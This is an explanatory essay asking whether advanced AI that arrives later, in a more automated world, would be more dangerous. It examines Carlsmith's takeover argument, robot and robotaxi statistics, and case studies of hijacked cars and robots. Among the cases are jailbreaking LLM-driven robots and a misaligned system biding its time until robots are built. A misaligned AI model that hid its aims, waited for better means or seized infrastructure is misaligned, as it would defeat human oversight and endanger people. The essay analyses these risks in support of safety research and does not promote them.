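# Would advanced AI be more dangerous if it arrived in a more automated world?

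## What is the argument, and what does it assume?

Advanced AI here means AI that can do most of the cognitive work of skilled people, including planning and acting over long periods. An AI timeline is the time until such AI arrives. People who worry about the technology usually welcome a longer timeline, because researchers then have more years to make AI systems safe and governments have more years to prepare.

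According to one argument, advanced AI could be more dangerous if it arrived later, because the world will be more automated by then. Companies are installing robots, putting factories and power grids under computer control, and letting software make decisions that employees used to make. An advanced AI system that arrives in twenty years could therefore directly operate much more equipment than the same system could today, and so could do more harm if it turned against people.

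In this argument, a misaligned system is an AI system that pursues aims its developers and users did not intend. Misuse means that people deliberately use an AI system to do serious harm or seize power. In an AI takeover, AI systems gain lasting control over the decisions and resources that matter, against people's wishes. Means of action are the machines, connected systems and delegated powers through which software can change the world without a person carrying out the step. They include a lathe that takes its jobs over a network and a payment system that sends money without a clerk looking at each transfer, but not a lathe that a machinist works by hand.

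### Where the argument comes from

The clearest published version of the argument is two sentences in Joseph Carlsmith's long report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). Carlsmith wrote the report at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, to estimate how likely it is that AI systems will permanently disempower humanity by 2070. He considers systems that outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power in today's world (research, strategy, engineering, persuasion), make and carry out plans, and understand what power over people would let them do. He put the probability of catastrophe at about 5% in 2021 and raised it to more than 10% in May 2022.

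Automation matters at the step of Carlsmith's argument where AI systems that already seek power either succeed or fail. He lists eleven factors that could decide this, including secrecy, hacking, money, human labour and automated infrastructure. He writes that, other things equal, automated factories, laboratories, weapons, vehicles and electrical grids seem "much easier" for a misaligned system to control than infrastructure that needs human input and labour. He adds that much more of the world's infrastructure may be automated by the time anyone builds such systems. General-purpose robots and fast, precise, flexible manufacturing seem especially important to him because controlling them would give a system many more options for what to build.

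His entries on labour and secrecy suggest why automated equipment is easier to control, though he does not spell out the reason. To use human workers, a misaligned system has to pay them, make them promises, persuade them or coerce them. Any of them might refuse, or notice that something is wrong and tell others, whereas a machine carries out any valid command it receives.

Carlsmith draws no conclusion about timing. He says his main arguments do not require advanced systems to arrive in any particular period, and his one example of why timelines might matter concerns how much we can learn about later systems from today's. Even if automation helps a hostile system, it takes a further argument to show that a later arrival is more dangerous.

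People have taken that step in informal online discussion. In one version, proponents concede that an AI system probably could not kill everyone with a single secret feat of engineering, but argue that people are making takeover easier anyway. A system that already directs the weapons in a war and keeps the factories at full output would need much less calculation and creativity to take control. On this view, it would be better to get superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) now than in a later world full of robots and autonomous weapons, so a pause in AI development looks much less attractive than it first did. Proponents also expect AI abilities to improve gradually, which presumably fits the argument because gradual progress leaves time for the robots and weapons to spread first.

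### Four premises

Neither version sets out what it takes for granted. The argument needs four premises:

1. If advanced AI arrives later, it arrives in a more automated world.
2. More automation gives a hostile system of a given ability more means of action.
3. Without those extra means, the system would have done less harm.
4. Defences that mature over the same years do not cancel the gain.

A little notation shows how they fit together. Let H(a, m, d) stand for the harm to expect from a hostile system of ability a that finds means of action m and meets defences d. The argument claims that

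H(a, m_late, d_late) > H(a, m_early, d_early).

The first two premises together imply that m_late is larger than m_early. The third is that H rises with m at the level of ability in question. The fourth is that this rise is larger than any reduction in H from stronger defences. The inequality does not follow without all four premises.

The argument assumes that a later world will be more automated, but this could be wrong if the automation that matters most depends on advanced AI. A robot that can do unfamiliar manual work in an unfamiliar building needs a good deal of judgement. If only advanced AI can supply that judgement, a ten-year delay to advanced AI delays the robot by ten years as well. The world would then look much the same when advanced AI arrived as it would have without the delay, at least in the respect that Carlsmith considers most important. Commenters on *AI risks are not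 fundamentally unique*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, disagree about whether this kind of automation depends on further AI progress. One expects that if AI capability froze at 2027 levels, economic growth would still climb comfortably above 5% a year as firms adapted existing AI to things like robotics. Another is very sceptical and asks whether this assumes that a pause would not affect progress on general-purpose robots. The first replies that it does, because current AI already has enough general intelligence, but gives no data to support this expectation.

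The premise about means of action depends on Carlsmith's phrase "other things equal". A machine adds to a hostile system's options only if the system can reach it and put it to a new use. An industrial press that is controlled from a panel on the factory floor and can make only one part adds very little. A count of installed robots could therefore overstate or understate a hostile system's options, and doubling the number of machines might add little to them if owners keep the machines isolated and specialised.

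People will probably disagree most about the claim that a shortage of machines would otherwise have held the system back. A sufficiently capable system might get what it wants without them by hiring, deceiving or threatening people, or by trying to invent the technology it lacks. Carlsmith lists all of these as possible routes to power. Existing automation would then save the system some effort but change the outcome little. A system too weak to break into well-guarded machines, or to coordinate them once inside, would fail even in a more automated world. The premise therefore holds only for systems that are capable enough to exploit automation but not capable enough to succeed without it.

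There are reasons to think that this band exists. Carlsmith warns against assuming that "better than human" means "arbitrarily capable", since developing technology can require laboratories, workers, physical experiments and a lot of time. Semiconductor plants, for example, cost billions of dollars. Others in online debates argue that much of the fear of a sudden takeover rests on the assumption that superintelligence makes supply lines and physical acquisition almost effortless. If it does not, they say, a hostile system has to do slow and visible work to obtain chips and robots. These arguments do not show that the first advanced systems will fall inside the band.

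The answer also depends on what the hostile system is trying to do. Causing great damage takes less automation than running the world afterwards. To run the world, a system would need what the researcher Ajeya Cotra calls self-sufficient AI, meaning AI systems and machines that could maintain and multiply themselves with no human labour. Until such AI exists, people keep some bargaining power. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) describes how people could lose that power once machines can sustain and expand an economy entirely without humans, because humanity would then have no trade leverage over them.

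The same premise has another problem, because a misaligned system that arrives early and finds few machines it can use might hold back. Carlsmith notes that systems with long-term objectives may have good reason to behave well long after deployment, for as long as openly seeking power is not worth the risk. Such a system could wait for companies to build the robots, and might help build them. Early arrival would then postpone the danger, and would reduce the overall harm only if people used the delay to discover and correct the misalignment. The simple inequality above does not capture this because it compares the two worlds only at the moment of arrival.

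On defences, the strongest challenge comes from Carlsmith himself. Just before his list of factors, he says that a system's success in seeking power depends on the constraints and opposition it meets as well as its own capability. He adds that the world such systems enter would likely have "substantially more sophisticated capacities" for detecting, constraining and defending against bad AI behaviour, and that other AI systems may strengthen those capacities. He makes a similar point about hacking, since even a skilled hacker has to get past the cybersecurity of its own time. He says better defences are "likely", but only that more automation "may" have happened. Citing only his passage on automated infrastructure as evidence that later is worse would therefore leave out part of his view.

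If defences do keep pace, the argument fails even if its other premises are true. Evidence that robots or connected power grids create new dangers cannot settle the matter, because the premise is about whether dangers grow more than defences do. Carlsmith adds that a misaligned system may also meet other misaligned systems with different aims, which might compete or cooperate with it, so they don't clearly count as either a danger or a defence.

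### Why the system's ability must stay fixed

The argument has to compare the same AI system arriving earlier and arriving later, or it will mix several separate claims. The online version described above does mix them. It contrasts one or two years of rapid progress in algorithms, with no improvement in hardware, with a slower route of five to ten years that ends with a sudden jump in ability, chips modelled on the brain, robots everywhere and perhaps a war between autonomous weapons. The slower route does sound worse, but only the robots and weapons belong to the argument about automation. Better chips and a sudden jump in ability would make the AI itself more formidable or harder to prepare for, even in a world without robots.

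Holding ability constant takes care because common definitions of it depend on the surrounding world. Carlsmith defines advanced capability partly by tasks that grant significant power "in today's world". That suits his purpose but not a comparison across decades, because the tasks that bring power change as automation spreads. Skill at winning over a workforce is of little use in a factory that has none, while skill at breaking into control software becomes more useful. For a fair comparison, ability has to mean how well the system reasons, plans, writes code and persuades, so that the comparison can test what it achieves with those skills. In defining capability, Carlsmith refers to a distinction by Eric Drexler, a researcher on advanced technologies, between "supercapabilities", which concern what a system can do, and "superpowers", which concern what it can do against the resistance it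 actually faces.

A later world will probably contain more computers, and Carlsmith observes that extra computing power lets an AI system run more copies of itself or run faster. The cleanest way to compare the two dates is to assume that the system starts with the same resources at both, and to count any additional computers it could buy or seize as part of the world it arrives in.

The argument also holds the system's aims fixed, which limits what it can prove. The total risk of takeover depends on how likely an advanced system is to be misaligned and how likely a misaligned system is to succeed, and the automation argument concerns only the second. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a ten-year delay halved the chance of misalignment through better research but raised a misaligned system's chance of success by 50%. The total risk would fall by a quarter (0.5 × 1.5 = 0.75), even if every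 premise about automation were true. So the argument cannot by itself justify opposing a pause, although its online version tries to. Forethought, a research organisation, judges that longer timelines lower takeover risk overall.

### Misaligned systems and misuse

Carlsmith's report deals with unintended disempowerment. The premises also apply to misuse, but differently, and evidence for one case can be weak evidence for the other.

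The threats differ most in whether a shortage of machines limits them. A misaligned system starts with no way to do physical work. People who misuse AI can at least do such work themselves, and a government has an army and a civil service. Automation could let a small group do far more than its members could alone. A leader who wants to seize power may already have formal command of enough people and lack only their willingness to obey, so machines matter mainly as replacements for those who might refuse.

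Also, deterrence that works well against misuse could do little against misalignment. States can at least sometimes identify, threaten and punish human attackers. Carlsmith notes that a misaligned AI system may lack the "return address" that deterrence by mutual destruction requires, and may be able to keep back-up copies of itself.

The boundary between misuse and loss of control is not always sharp. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) treats threats from rival states and terrorists separately from loss of control over AI, yet it counts an individual deliberately unleashing a powerful system as loss of control. Releasing the system is misuse, but the system may then act in ways its user didn't want.

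### A thin literature and its neighbours

Very little writing addresses the argument directly. It appears in passages of works on other subjects and in comments under posts, and these do not test the four premises one by one. Most of the much larger literature on automation and the loss of human control makes a different claim, so its conclusions do not necessarily apply here.

*Superintelligence Strategy* describes a cycle of dependence in which AI-managed operations set the pace, people need more AI to keep up, and essential infrastructure eventually cannot be separated from AI without risking collapse. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) similarly says that people may hand over more and more functions for convenience. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), the economy, culture and the state each drift away from human preferences as AI takes over work that people used to do, and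 drift in one can worsen drift in the others. *AI Challenges for Society and Ethics* (2022) suggests that this kind of gradual loss of control may be more plausible than a takeover by one system whose intelligence rises rapidly.

In these accounts, people lose control by relying on automation, without any system having to seize it. In the argument about later arrival, automation is equipment already in place when a hostile system appears. The two problems can reinforce each other. If people can no longer shut down automated infrastructure without ruinous consequences, or have lost the skills to run it by hand, they also lose one of their best responses to a hostile system. Some defences would then weaken over time while others improved.

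Related works offer less support for the premise that automation grows during a delay. *AI Challenges for Society and Ethics* states two assumptions behind its concern: that AI will become capable enough to make automating most of the economy possible and desirable, and that such AI might not be fully aligned with people or understandable to them. Under the first assumption, capable AI comes before most of the automation and brings it about. The argument about later arrival requires much of that automation to happen before advanced AI arrives, using the weaker AI and ordinary engineering available during the delay.

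## How automated is the world, and would automation continue if advanced AI came late?

Most robots in use today do not need anything close to advanced AI. The typical factory robot is an arm that repeats a programmed movement, and manufacturers have bought such arms since General Motors put the first one to work in 1961. Sales of these arms can keep growing even if advanced AI takes a long time to arrive. Robots for unfamiliar manual work may have to wait for advanced AI, so growth in one kind of robot is poor evidence about growth in the other.

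### Factory robots

The International Federation of Robotics (IFR), the robot industry's trade body, publishes the standard count of factory robots. It counts manipulators, mostly mechanical arms, that move along at least three axes and that users can reprogram for different jobs. According to IFR's *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*, factories installed more than 600,000 of them in 2025, 11% more than the year before. The number in use grew by 9% to 5 million, more than twice the number seven years earlier.

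Nearly all of the increase in installations came from China. A Bulgarian news report, Таралеж's *Пет милиона робота вече работят във фабрики по целия свят*, gives a more exact world total of about 603,000, which is about 61,000 more than the 542,000 that IFR's *World Robotics 2025 report* (2025) gives for 2024. China's installations rose by almost 60,000 to 354,000, or 59% of the world total. Elsewhere, gains and losses roughly cancelled out. Installations rose by 12% in the United States and 15% in India but fell by 19% in Japan and 8% in Germany. The world market had also been flat before that, with the 2024 total 2% below the 2022 record.

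The growth of factory robots over the next decade may therefore depend more on Chinese industry and policy than on AI research. Chinese policy currently favours that growth. IFR's *China Makes AI-powered Robots Core of National Strategy* (2026) describes a five-year plan, running to 2030, that puts robotics at the centre of the country's industrial system.

Five million robots is still a small number compared with the manufacturing workforce. IFR's *Robot Density Highest in South Korea, Singapore and Germany* (2026) gives a world average of 152 robots per 10,000 manufacturing employees, or one robot for every 66 people. The United States has 323 per 10,000, and China has 193, up 147% in five years. South Korea has the most, at 1,066, but even there manufacturers employ more than nine people for each robot. People still set up the production lines, program and repair the robots, and do the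 jobs that robots do badly.

South Korea may also offer some indication of where this kind of automation slows down. Its manufacturers have installed around 31,000 robots a year since 2019, with no upward trend, although IFR thinks new investment by carmakers could raise the number in 2027. South Korea is the most automated country in the world, yet its manufacturers still employ nine people per robot. This suggests that today's robot arms may run out of suitable work long before factories can operate without workers, though one country is weak evidence.

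IFR expects annual robot installations to rise to 655,000 in 2026 and 806,000 in 2029, growth of between 7% and 8% a year. IFR is a trade body with an interest in optimism, but most of its reasons are ordinary. Populations are ageing, some countries are short of workers, and companies are moving production to places where wages are high. These pressures would not ease if AI research stalled. But a stall could slow the other developments IFR mentions: advances in AI and machine vision, which widen the range of jobs robots can do, and easier programming, which makes robots cheaper to install.

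### Mobile robots and humanoids

Sales of robots for use outside the production line are growing faster, from a smaller base. IFR's *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* puts them at almost 250,000 robots in 2025. Nearly half of these robots move goods, for instance around warehouses, and most of the others guide visitors, serve customers or clean floors. The total covers only a sample of 238 suppliers, so actual sales were probably higher.

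Humanoid robots matter more to the argument, because a machine with arms, hands and legs could in principle do many jobs in buildings designed for people. Worldwide shipments approached 18,000 in 2025, about six times the 2024 total, according to figures from the market research firm IDC reported in *Chinese vendors dominate humanoid robot market in 2025* (Tarre, 2026). They reached nearly 25,000 in the first half of 2026 alone, according to later IDC figures reported in *Humanoid Robot Shipments Jump 432%, China Has 95% Market Share* (Koetsier, 2026). The average price fell from about $37,000 to just under $30,000 in a year.

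However, nobody has a reliable count. ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) lists three other counts for the same six months: 19,100 from Smart Analytics Global, more than 22,000 from Counterpoint Research, and more than 30,000 from a Chinese industry alliance that counted only Chinese vendors. Different definitions probably explain part of the gap. IFR, which counts only full-size humanoids for commercial and professional work, found about 7,000 sold in all of 2025.

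Most humanoid robots do not yet do ordinary work. IDC found that about 69% of those shipped in the first half of 2026 went to laboratories, classrooms, exhibition stages and government data centres, down from 83.8% a year earlier. Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Shipments Soar Nearly 300 Percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026) puts entertainment, research and producing training data at more than 60% of shipments, manufacturing at 13%, and warehousing and logistics at 5%. Those shares imply that about 4,000 humanoids went to factories and warehouses in that half-year, while factories were installing industrial robots at a rate of about 300,000 every six months.

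Smart Analytics Global disagrees, estimating that industrial and commercial uses made up more than 70% of shipments, according to TechRepublic's *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge 272% as Chinese Vendors Capture 97% Share*. The firms may define these categories differently, since a robot that a shop hires to dance at an opening could count as either entertainment or commercial use. Observations from inside factories fit the lower estimates better. Carmakers that test humanoids usually have fewer than ten, according to Таралеж, and IFR says that many humanoids still need a person to operate them remotely.

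Forecasts of humanoid robot shipments are unreliable and could be too low or too high. Omdia's *Global humanoid robot shipments to exceed 10,000 units by 2027* (2024) forecast 38,000 shipments in 2030, a number the industry will probably pass in 2026. In April 2026, IDC forecast more than 510,000 for 2030, and by the end of September it had raised that to more than 750,000. But these are forecasts of sales, and sales to laboratories and for stage performances could level off if the robots do not become useful elsewhere.

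### Cars without drivers

Robotaxis are the clearest case of flexible machines working among the public. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, gave about 50,000 paid rides a week in May 2024 and more than 500,000 a week in 2026, according to UA.News' *Waymo opens robotaxi access to teens in six US cities*. By the end of June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, and El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026) reports that they are adding about 50 million each quarter. At that rate, Waymo would double its total in less than a year and a half.

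Robotaxi fleets remain small. Waymo has about 4,000 cars and wants 20,000 by the end of 2027, according to Stumpf's *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* (2026), which relies on unnamed sources who spoke to the news site Semafor. In China, Pony.ai had 2,768 robotaxis at the end of September 2026 and WeRide had more than 1,800 at the end of July, according to Huxiu's *小马智行2026年Q3营收2.99亿元创新高，Robotaxi收入同比增长165.4%但盈利未转正* (2026). Tesla had registered 1,302 in Texas by 11 November, up from 739 a month earlier. Tesla Mag's *Robotaxi au Texas* (2026), which took the number from the state's public register, notes that a registered vehicle is not necessarily in service. These add up to about 10,000 vehicles, in a world with more than a billion cars. The total leaves out Baidu's Apollo Go, which operates in 30 cities.

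Driverless taxis still need human workers. UA.News' *Waymo aims for 20,000 robotaxis by end of 2027* mentions remote operators who step in when a car meets a problem, and depot staff who charge and maintain the vehicles. Running the cars efficiently is also hard. *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) uses data from California's regulator to show that Waymo's cars now drive nearly half their miles without a passenger.

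Still, robotaxis are evidence that useful machines can work in messy surroundings without advanced AI. Waymo reports that its cars have 82% fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers on the same streets, and they do this without any system that could do most skilled people's cognitive work. Engineers achieved this by limiting the task. The cars drive only in cities where the company has mapped the streets and tested them, and they call for human help when they are stuck. Other manual jobs may be automated the same way, one at a time and at considerable expense.

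### Drones, factories with few staff, and software

Armed forces buy drones in far larger numbers than taxi companies buy cars. Ukraine's manufacturers were building them by the million in 2024. A pilot chooses the target for most small attack drones and steers them by radio or fibre-optic cable. On some models, software takes over for the last stretch if jamming cuts the link. Production totals therefore overstate how much of the work software does. But drones can become more autonomous before advanced AI arrives, because jamming gives both sides a pressing reason to add autonomy, and a small model is enough to follow a vehicle in a camera image.

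Factories that run with almost nobody on the floor also predate modern AI. Fanuc, a Japanese maker of industrial robots, has used robots to build robots since the early 2000s, for long stretches without staff at the machines. It can do this because its products are standardised and it controls the design of both the parts and the production line. People still plan production and maintain the equipment. National figures on robot density show that such plants are far from the norm.

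Delegating decisions to software could spread faster than any of these machines. A company that wants software to approve refunds or reorder stock needs no new building or machinery, though it must connect the software to its records and decide which mistakes it can tolerate. If AI models stopped improving tomorrow, companies would still have years of such work to do with existing models, so a stall in research would probably slow this kind of automation least.

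### Why advanced AI might come late

Whatever delays advanced AI might also delay robots, by an amount that depends on the cause. The argument about later arrival leaves this out because it is based only on the date when advanced AI arrives.

Suppose that general AI stalled because researchers ran out of ways to improve it. Chips, engineers and investors would still be available, and some might move to robotics. Demand for robots from ageing societies and high-wage factories would be unchanged. This is the most favourable case for the premise, but robotics would still be affected. Many new robots use vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and instructions into movements. Developers usually build these on top of general models already trained on text and pictures. Counterpoint Research sees robot makers combining vision-language-action models with "world models", which predict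 what will happen next in a physical scene, and expects the combination to help robots cope with unfamiliar tasks. If general models stopped improving, robot makers would lose improvements that they now get without having to develop them themselves.

Robot makers may need training data more than they need those inherited improvements. Epoch AI, an organisation that studies trends in AI, finds that the largest models for robot manipulation (grasping and moving objects) train on roughly 1% of the compute (total calculation) that frontier models in other fields use. A robotics company could therefore increase its training compute a hundredfold before reaching the scale of the largest models elsewhere, and Epoch AI considers data the more likely limit. Language models could learn from the text on the internet, but there is no comparable store of recorded hand movements and grip forces.

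The humanoids in laboratories and data centres may therefore be less idle than they look, since some of their owners bought them to produce the recordings that robot models lack. That work could continue if general AI stalled, and it might eventually produce capable robots without any breakthrough in reasoning. It might also prove too slow and expensive, in which case the premise fails for the robots that Carlsmith thinks matter most.

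A shortage of money would be much worse for robots. When investors withdrew from self-driving companies in 2022, Pony.ai's chief executive told his staff that survival was the company's first goal, Huxiu reports. Over the next two years Pony.ai's robotaxi revenue fell from about $9.0 million to $7.3 million a year, and robot trucks made up more of its business. Robotaxi revenue later grew again, reaching $17.8 million in the third quarter of 2026, but the company made an operating loss of $68.7 million that quarter on total revenue of $44.6 million, wallstreetONLINE's *75 % mehr Umsatz* reports. Waymo is financing its expansion partly with $5 billion of new debt. If advanced AI came late because investors had lost patience with AI in general, companies like these would probably shrink too.

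Demand for ordinary factory robots would fall less, because manufacturers buy them to cut existing costs and do not need to believe in a distant payoff. Still, installations were flat between 2022 and 2024 even without a collapse in AI investment, and they would presumably fall in a deep recession.

The remaining possibility is that governments limit AI on purpose, in which case the effect on robotics would depend heavily on the method. A ban on training runs above a certain size would leave most robotics unaffected, because on Epoch AI's figures the training runs for the largest robotic manipulation models are about a hundred times smaller than those such a ban would target. A cap on the supply of chips would raise prices for every buyer, including robot companies, and make robots that need powerful onboard chips more expensive to build. The argument that a pause would only fill the world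 with robots for a later AI to use therefore depends on the kind of pause.

### An argument over 2030

The commenters on the Effective Altruism Forum who disagreed about a freeze at 2027 levels also argued about this. The more optimistic of them expects robots to replace at least 10% of manual labour by 2030 even if a pause begins by 2027. This commenter thinks the remaining work is fairly ordinary engineering: choosing which robots to mass-produce, training them for particular kinds of work, and perhaps making chips that use less energy.

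The same commenter argues that rapid progress in general AI gives robot companies a reason to wait, because the models of 2028 will probably learn new jobs faster and a company that commits to a design now may regret it. If a pause meant that manufacturers no longer expected much better models next year, they might settle on a design and start building it in bulk. The pause could then speed up some automation even as it slowed the underlying research. Nobody in the exchange offers evidence on how large this effect would be.

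The sceptic does not expect 10% by 2030 with or without a pause. The sceptic argues that most advocates of a pause want to restrict the supply of AI chips, which are also used to train robots. They accept that robotics lacks data more than compute, but one of the main ways to get that data is to simulate robots, which takes a lot of compute. Restricting chips would therefore slow robots too, though less directly and less severely than it would slow language models.

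That reply sensibly corrects the impression given by Epoch AI's 1% figure, which covers the training of models but not necessarily the simulations that produce their training data. Robotics may therefore depend on chips more heavily than the figure suggests. How much more depends on whether simulated practice transfers well to real objects, and on whether companies find it cheaper to record people and robots at work.

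The sceptic has the stronger case on the forecast itself, though much depends on what it means to replace 10% of manual labour. The sceptic proposes a strict reading, in which robots would by the start of 2030 have fully taken over at least a tenth of the physical tasks that American workers did entirely by hand at the start of 2026. The United States has tens of millions of manual workers, so a tenth of their work is the work of several million people. IDC's raised forecast for the whole world is about 750,000 humanoids a year by 2030. Even if each robot could do the work of three people by running day and night, American employers would need to take most of the world's output for several years, and the robots would have to work far better than today's. Warehouse machines and robotaxis would help, but probably not enough. The sceptic accepts that a weaker version of the claim might come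 true.

None of this weakens the first premise much. The two commenters disagree about the next three or four years, while the argument about later arrival concerns the next ten or twenty. Even the sceptic expects a limit on chips to slow robotics less than language models.

### How slowly useful machines spread

Automation may also spread slowly, as electric motors did in American factories. Motors supplied less than 5% of the factories' mechanical power in 1899, nearly two decades after the first commercial power stations opened, and the economic historian Paul David found that they took roughly another two decades to reach half. The technology worked long before then, but factory owners had buildings and machinery laid out around a central steam engine, which drove every machine through shafts and belts. Many put an electric motor where the engine had been. The large gains came when they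 gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the floor to suit the flow of work, which often meant waiting until an old plant was due for replacement.

Robots have also spread slowly. More than sixty years after the first one started work, factories have an average of one for every 66 employees. Google began its self-driving project in 2009, and seventeen years later Waymo has about 4,000 cars. Once a machine works, its numbers can rise quickly, as Waymo's tenfold increase in rides shows. But early growth rates are measured from a very small base, and they tend to fall when a company has to build depots, get permission in each new city and find customers who are harder to please.

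Automation spreads slowly, which limits how much more automated the world could become if advanced AI came ten years later. But slow spread also makes it more likely that automation would continue during the delay, because many companies will not yet have adopted a technology that takes decades to spread. Much of the automation of the 2030s will come from companies adopting machines that already exist in 2026, and this would continue for years even if AI research stopped completely.

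### Ten and twenty years on

We can roughly calculate how many factory robots will be in use by assuming that each lasts twelve years, which fits the IFR totals reasonably well. The number then depends on how many robots factories install from now on.

| Installations after 2025 | In use, end of 2036 | In use, end of 2046 |
|---|---|---|
| Stay at 603,000 a year | 7.2 million | 7.2 million |
| Follow IFR's forecast to 2029, then stay at 806,000 | 9.2 million | 9.7 million |
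| Rise fast enough for the total in use to keep growing by 9% a year | 13 million | 31 million |

If annual robot installations stay at their 2025 level, the number of robots in use will still rise by about 40%, because the robots wearing out were installed in years when sales were much lower. Only a fall in sales would prevent this. Reaching 31 million robots, the top of the range, would require growth to continue at its 2025 pace for two decades, which China cannot sustain alone. Even then, if the manufacturing workforce stayed the same size, the world would have about 930 robots per 10,000 manufacturing employees, slightly fewer than South Korea's 1,066 today.

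The number of robotaxis could grow much more and they could still be a small part of traffic. If today's roughly 10,000 doubled every year for ten years, there would be about 10 million, at most 1% of the world's cars, though each would drive many more miles than a private car. Slower growth, to between a few hundred thousand and a few million, seems more likely, and would mostly require money, factories and permits.

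Forecasts are least reliable for general-purpose robots. If the main obstacle is a lack of data and companies can collect enough, there could conceivably be tens of millions of capable humanoids by the mid-2040s without advanced AI. If capable humanoids require advanced AI, the humanoids of 2046 may still do only a few prepared tasks under supervision.

In ten years, the world would therefore probably have 1.5 to 2.5 times as many factory robots as today, many more driverless vehicles and autonomous drones, and much more software making routine decisions. The range is wider after twenty years, from little further growth in factory robots to six times today's number. These estimates assume that whatever holds back AI does not also reduce investment and trade. If that assumption holds, the first premise looks sound for specialised machines and delegated decisions, but it remains a guess for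 general-purpose robots.

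## What could a hostile system do with robots, vehicles and automated factories?

If advanced AI arrives late, there will probably be many more specialised machines, but a hostile system could do far less with them than with general-purpose robots. It could use a welding arm only to weld or to disrupt welding, but a robot that could walk, carry things and use tools could do much of what a human accomplice does. The advantage a hostile system gains from automation depends mostly on which machines become common and how many of them it can reach at once.

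Coefficient Giving, the grant-maker formerly called Open Philanthropy, points out that software now does most of its physical harm through people, and that capable robots would change this. In its research note on robotics, it asks how bad cyberattacks on widely used robots could get and how preventable they are, and it offers funding to people who want to study these questions. The note does not estimate how large the danger is.

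### Robots as insiders

The fullest account of the danger is *Averting a Robot Catastrophe* (Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues, 2025), written for RAND, an American research organisation. It compares hijacked robots to insider threats. An insider is someone who already has legitimate access, such as an employee with a key. A robot that cleans offices or helps an elderly person at home has that kind of access because its owner has let it in, so the locks and guards that keep strangers out would not stop it if it were hijacked.

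Unlike human insiders, many robots could be turned hostile on the same day. Makers commonly update their robots over the internet. The maker signs each update with a secret key, and the robot should install only software with a valid signature. Anyone who gained control of the update system could send harmful software to the whole fleet, and every robot would accept it as genuine. Vermeer and colleagues warn that an attacker could be "one software update or hack away" from acting through robots wherever people use them.

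The same thing could happen through a flaw that many robots share. If a million robots came from one maker and ran the same software, one flaw could expose all of them, compared with at most 100,000 if they came equally from ten makers with wholly separate software. A large population of robots with varied software could therefore be safer than a smaller one that runs the same code. Vermeer and colleagues are particularly worried about Chinese firms becoming the main suppliers of robots to the United States, since a government with influence over the maker might not need to find a flaw.

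They list the possible harms in a table by type of attacker. An individual could use hijacked robots to stalk, extort or assault people or, at worst, to cause a single mass-casualty event. The table has no entry for catastrophic damage by an individual. An organised group could carry out a series of assaults, a terror campaign or several mass-casualty events. Hostile states could do anything from threatening leaders and their families to waging general warfare.

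All three types of attacker could use the same robots. They seem to differ mainly in how many they can seize and coordinate, and advanced AI could do that work for them. Vermeer and colleagues imagine AI agents that hijack robots for hire, which would give a lone criminal some of the reach of an organised group. The table covers only people who use AI, but the accompanying text also describes a misaligned system, alongside the most capable states, as able to coordinate large-scale attacks.

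The paper's most severe example is an attack on the ports of Los Angeles and Long Beach, in which hijacked machines damage fuel storage and block the roads and railways that emergency services need. About a million people live or work in the area, and the ports handle a third of the country's container shipping. The attacker would have to coordinate many kinds of machine from different makers, so exploiting a single flaw would probably not be enough.

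RAND's paper analyzes scenarios and includes no robot tests or probability estimates. It predicts that the benefits of robots will outweigh the risks in most settings, and suggests that existing security practices could reduce those risks if people applied them properly. Its concern is robots more capable than today's, combined with AI that can do any intellectual task a person can.

### What researchers have done to real cars and robots

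Security researchers have shown parts of this scenario on machines already in use. In 2015 Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek took control of a Jeep over the internet while a journalist was driving it on a motorway, and cut power to its wheels. Fiat Chrysler recalled 1.4 million vehicles to fix the software. The cars' mobile network provider also blocked this route, which protected owners who had not yet installed the fix.

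In 2024 Sam Curry and three other researchers found a flaw in Kia's online services that affected millions of cars. With a car's number plate, they could locate, unlock and start it, but not steer it or work its brakes. Kia fixed the flaw within about two months. Because the flaw was in Kia's own computers, the fix protected all the cars at once and owners did not have to do anything. Central control gives an intruder access to more machines, but it can also make a fix much quicker.

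In September 2025 Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre published a serious security flaw in several robots made by Unitree, a large Chinese manufacturer, including two humanoid models. A nearby intruder could take full control of a robot, which could then infect other Unitree robots within wireless range. This is the kind of shared flaw that Vermeer and colleagues had in mind. Unitree said that it had completed most of the fixes and would send them to customers. Nobody has published a reliable count of the robots affected.

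People can also "jailbreak" robots that take instructions through a language model, by wording a request so that the model ignores its safety rules. *Embodied AI* (Perlo, Robey and colleagues, 2025) reviews research showing that this is possible with commercial robot dogs and driver-assistance systems. A jailbroken robot could carry out dangerous physical tasks that it should have refused. This mainly concerns misuse, since the attacker still needs a way to give the robot instructions. A misaligned system that already ran the robot would not need to jailbreak it.

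Driverless cars can block city streets even without an attacker. When a power cut turned off traffic lights across part of San Francisco in December 2025, many Waymo cars stopped in the road and made the congestion worse. The cars ran the same software and faced the same unfamiliar situation, so they failed in the same way. An intruder who could stop a fleet could presumably choose a time and place that would cause more disruption.

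These cases show that a shared flaw can affect very large numbers of machines, but not that anyone could direct a whole fleet towards a complicated goal. Miller and Valasek spent a long time studying one model of car before they could interfere with how it drove, while the flaw that affected millions of Kias gave little control over them. A hostile AI system would need both wide access and detailed control, and would have to use them before the makers or network operators responded.

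### Why a hacked vacuum cleaner is not a hacked humanoid

In early 2026 a hobbyist who wanted to steer his own DJI robot vacuum with a game controller found that he could reach about 7,000 others in 24 countries. He could see through their cameras and drive them around. DJI fixed the fault. In 2024 intruders had taken control of vacuums made by Ecovacs, shouted abuse through their speakers and used one to chase a dog. These were frightening invasions of privacy, but even 7,000 vacuums acting together could do little physical damage.

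Vermeer and colleagues make the same comparison between a hacked Roomba and a hacked humanoid. They think the greatest danger comes from robots that can move freely, handle objects with dexterity, and run advanced AI onboard. Making a robot more useful to its owner also makes it more useful to anyone who takes it over.

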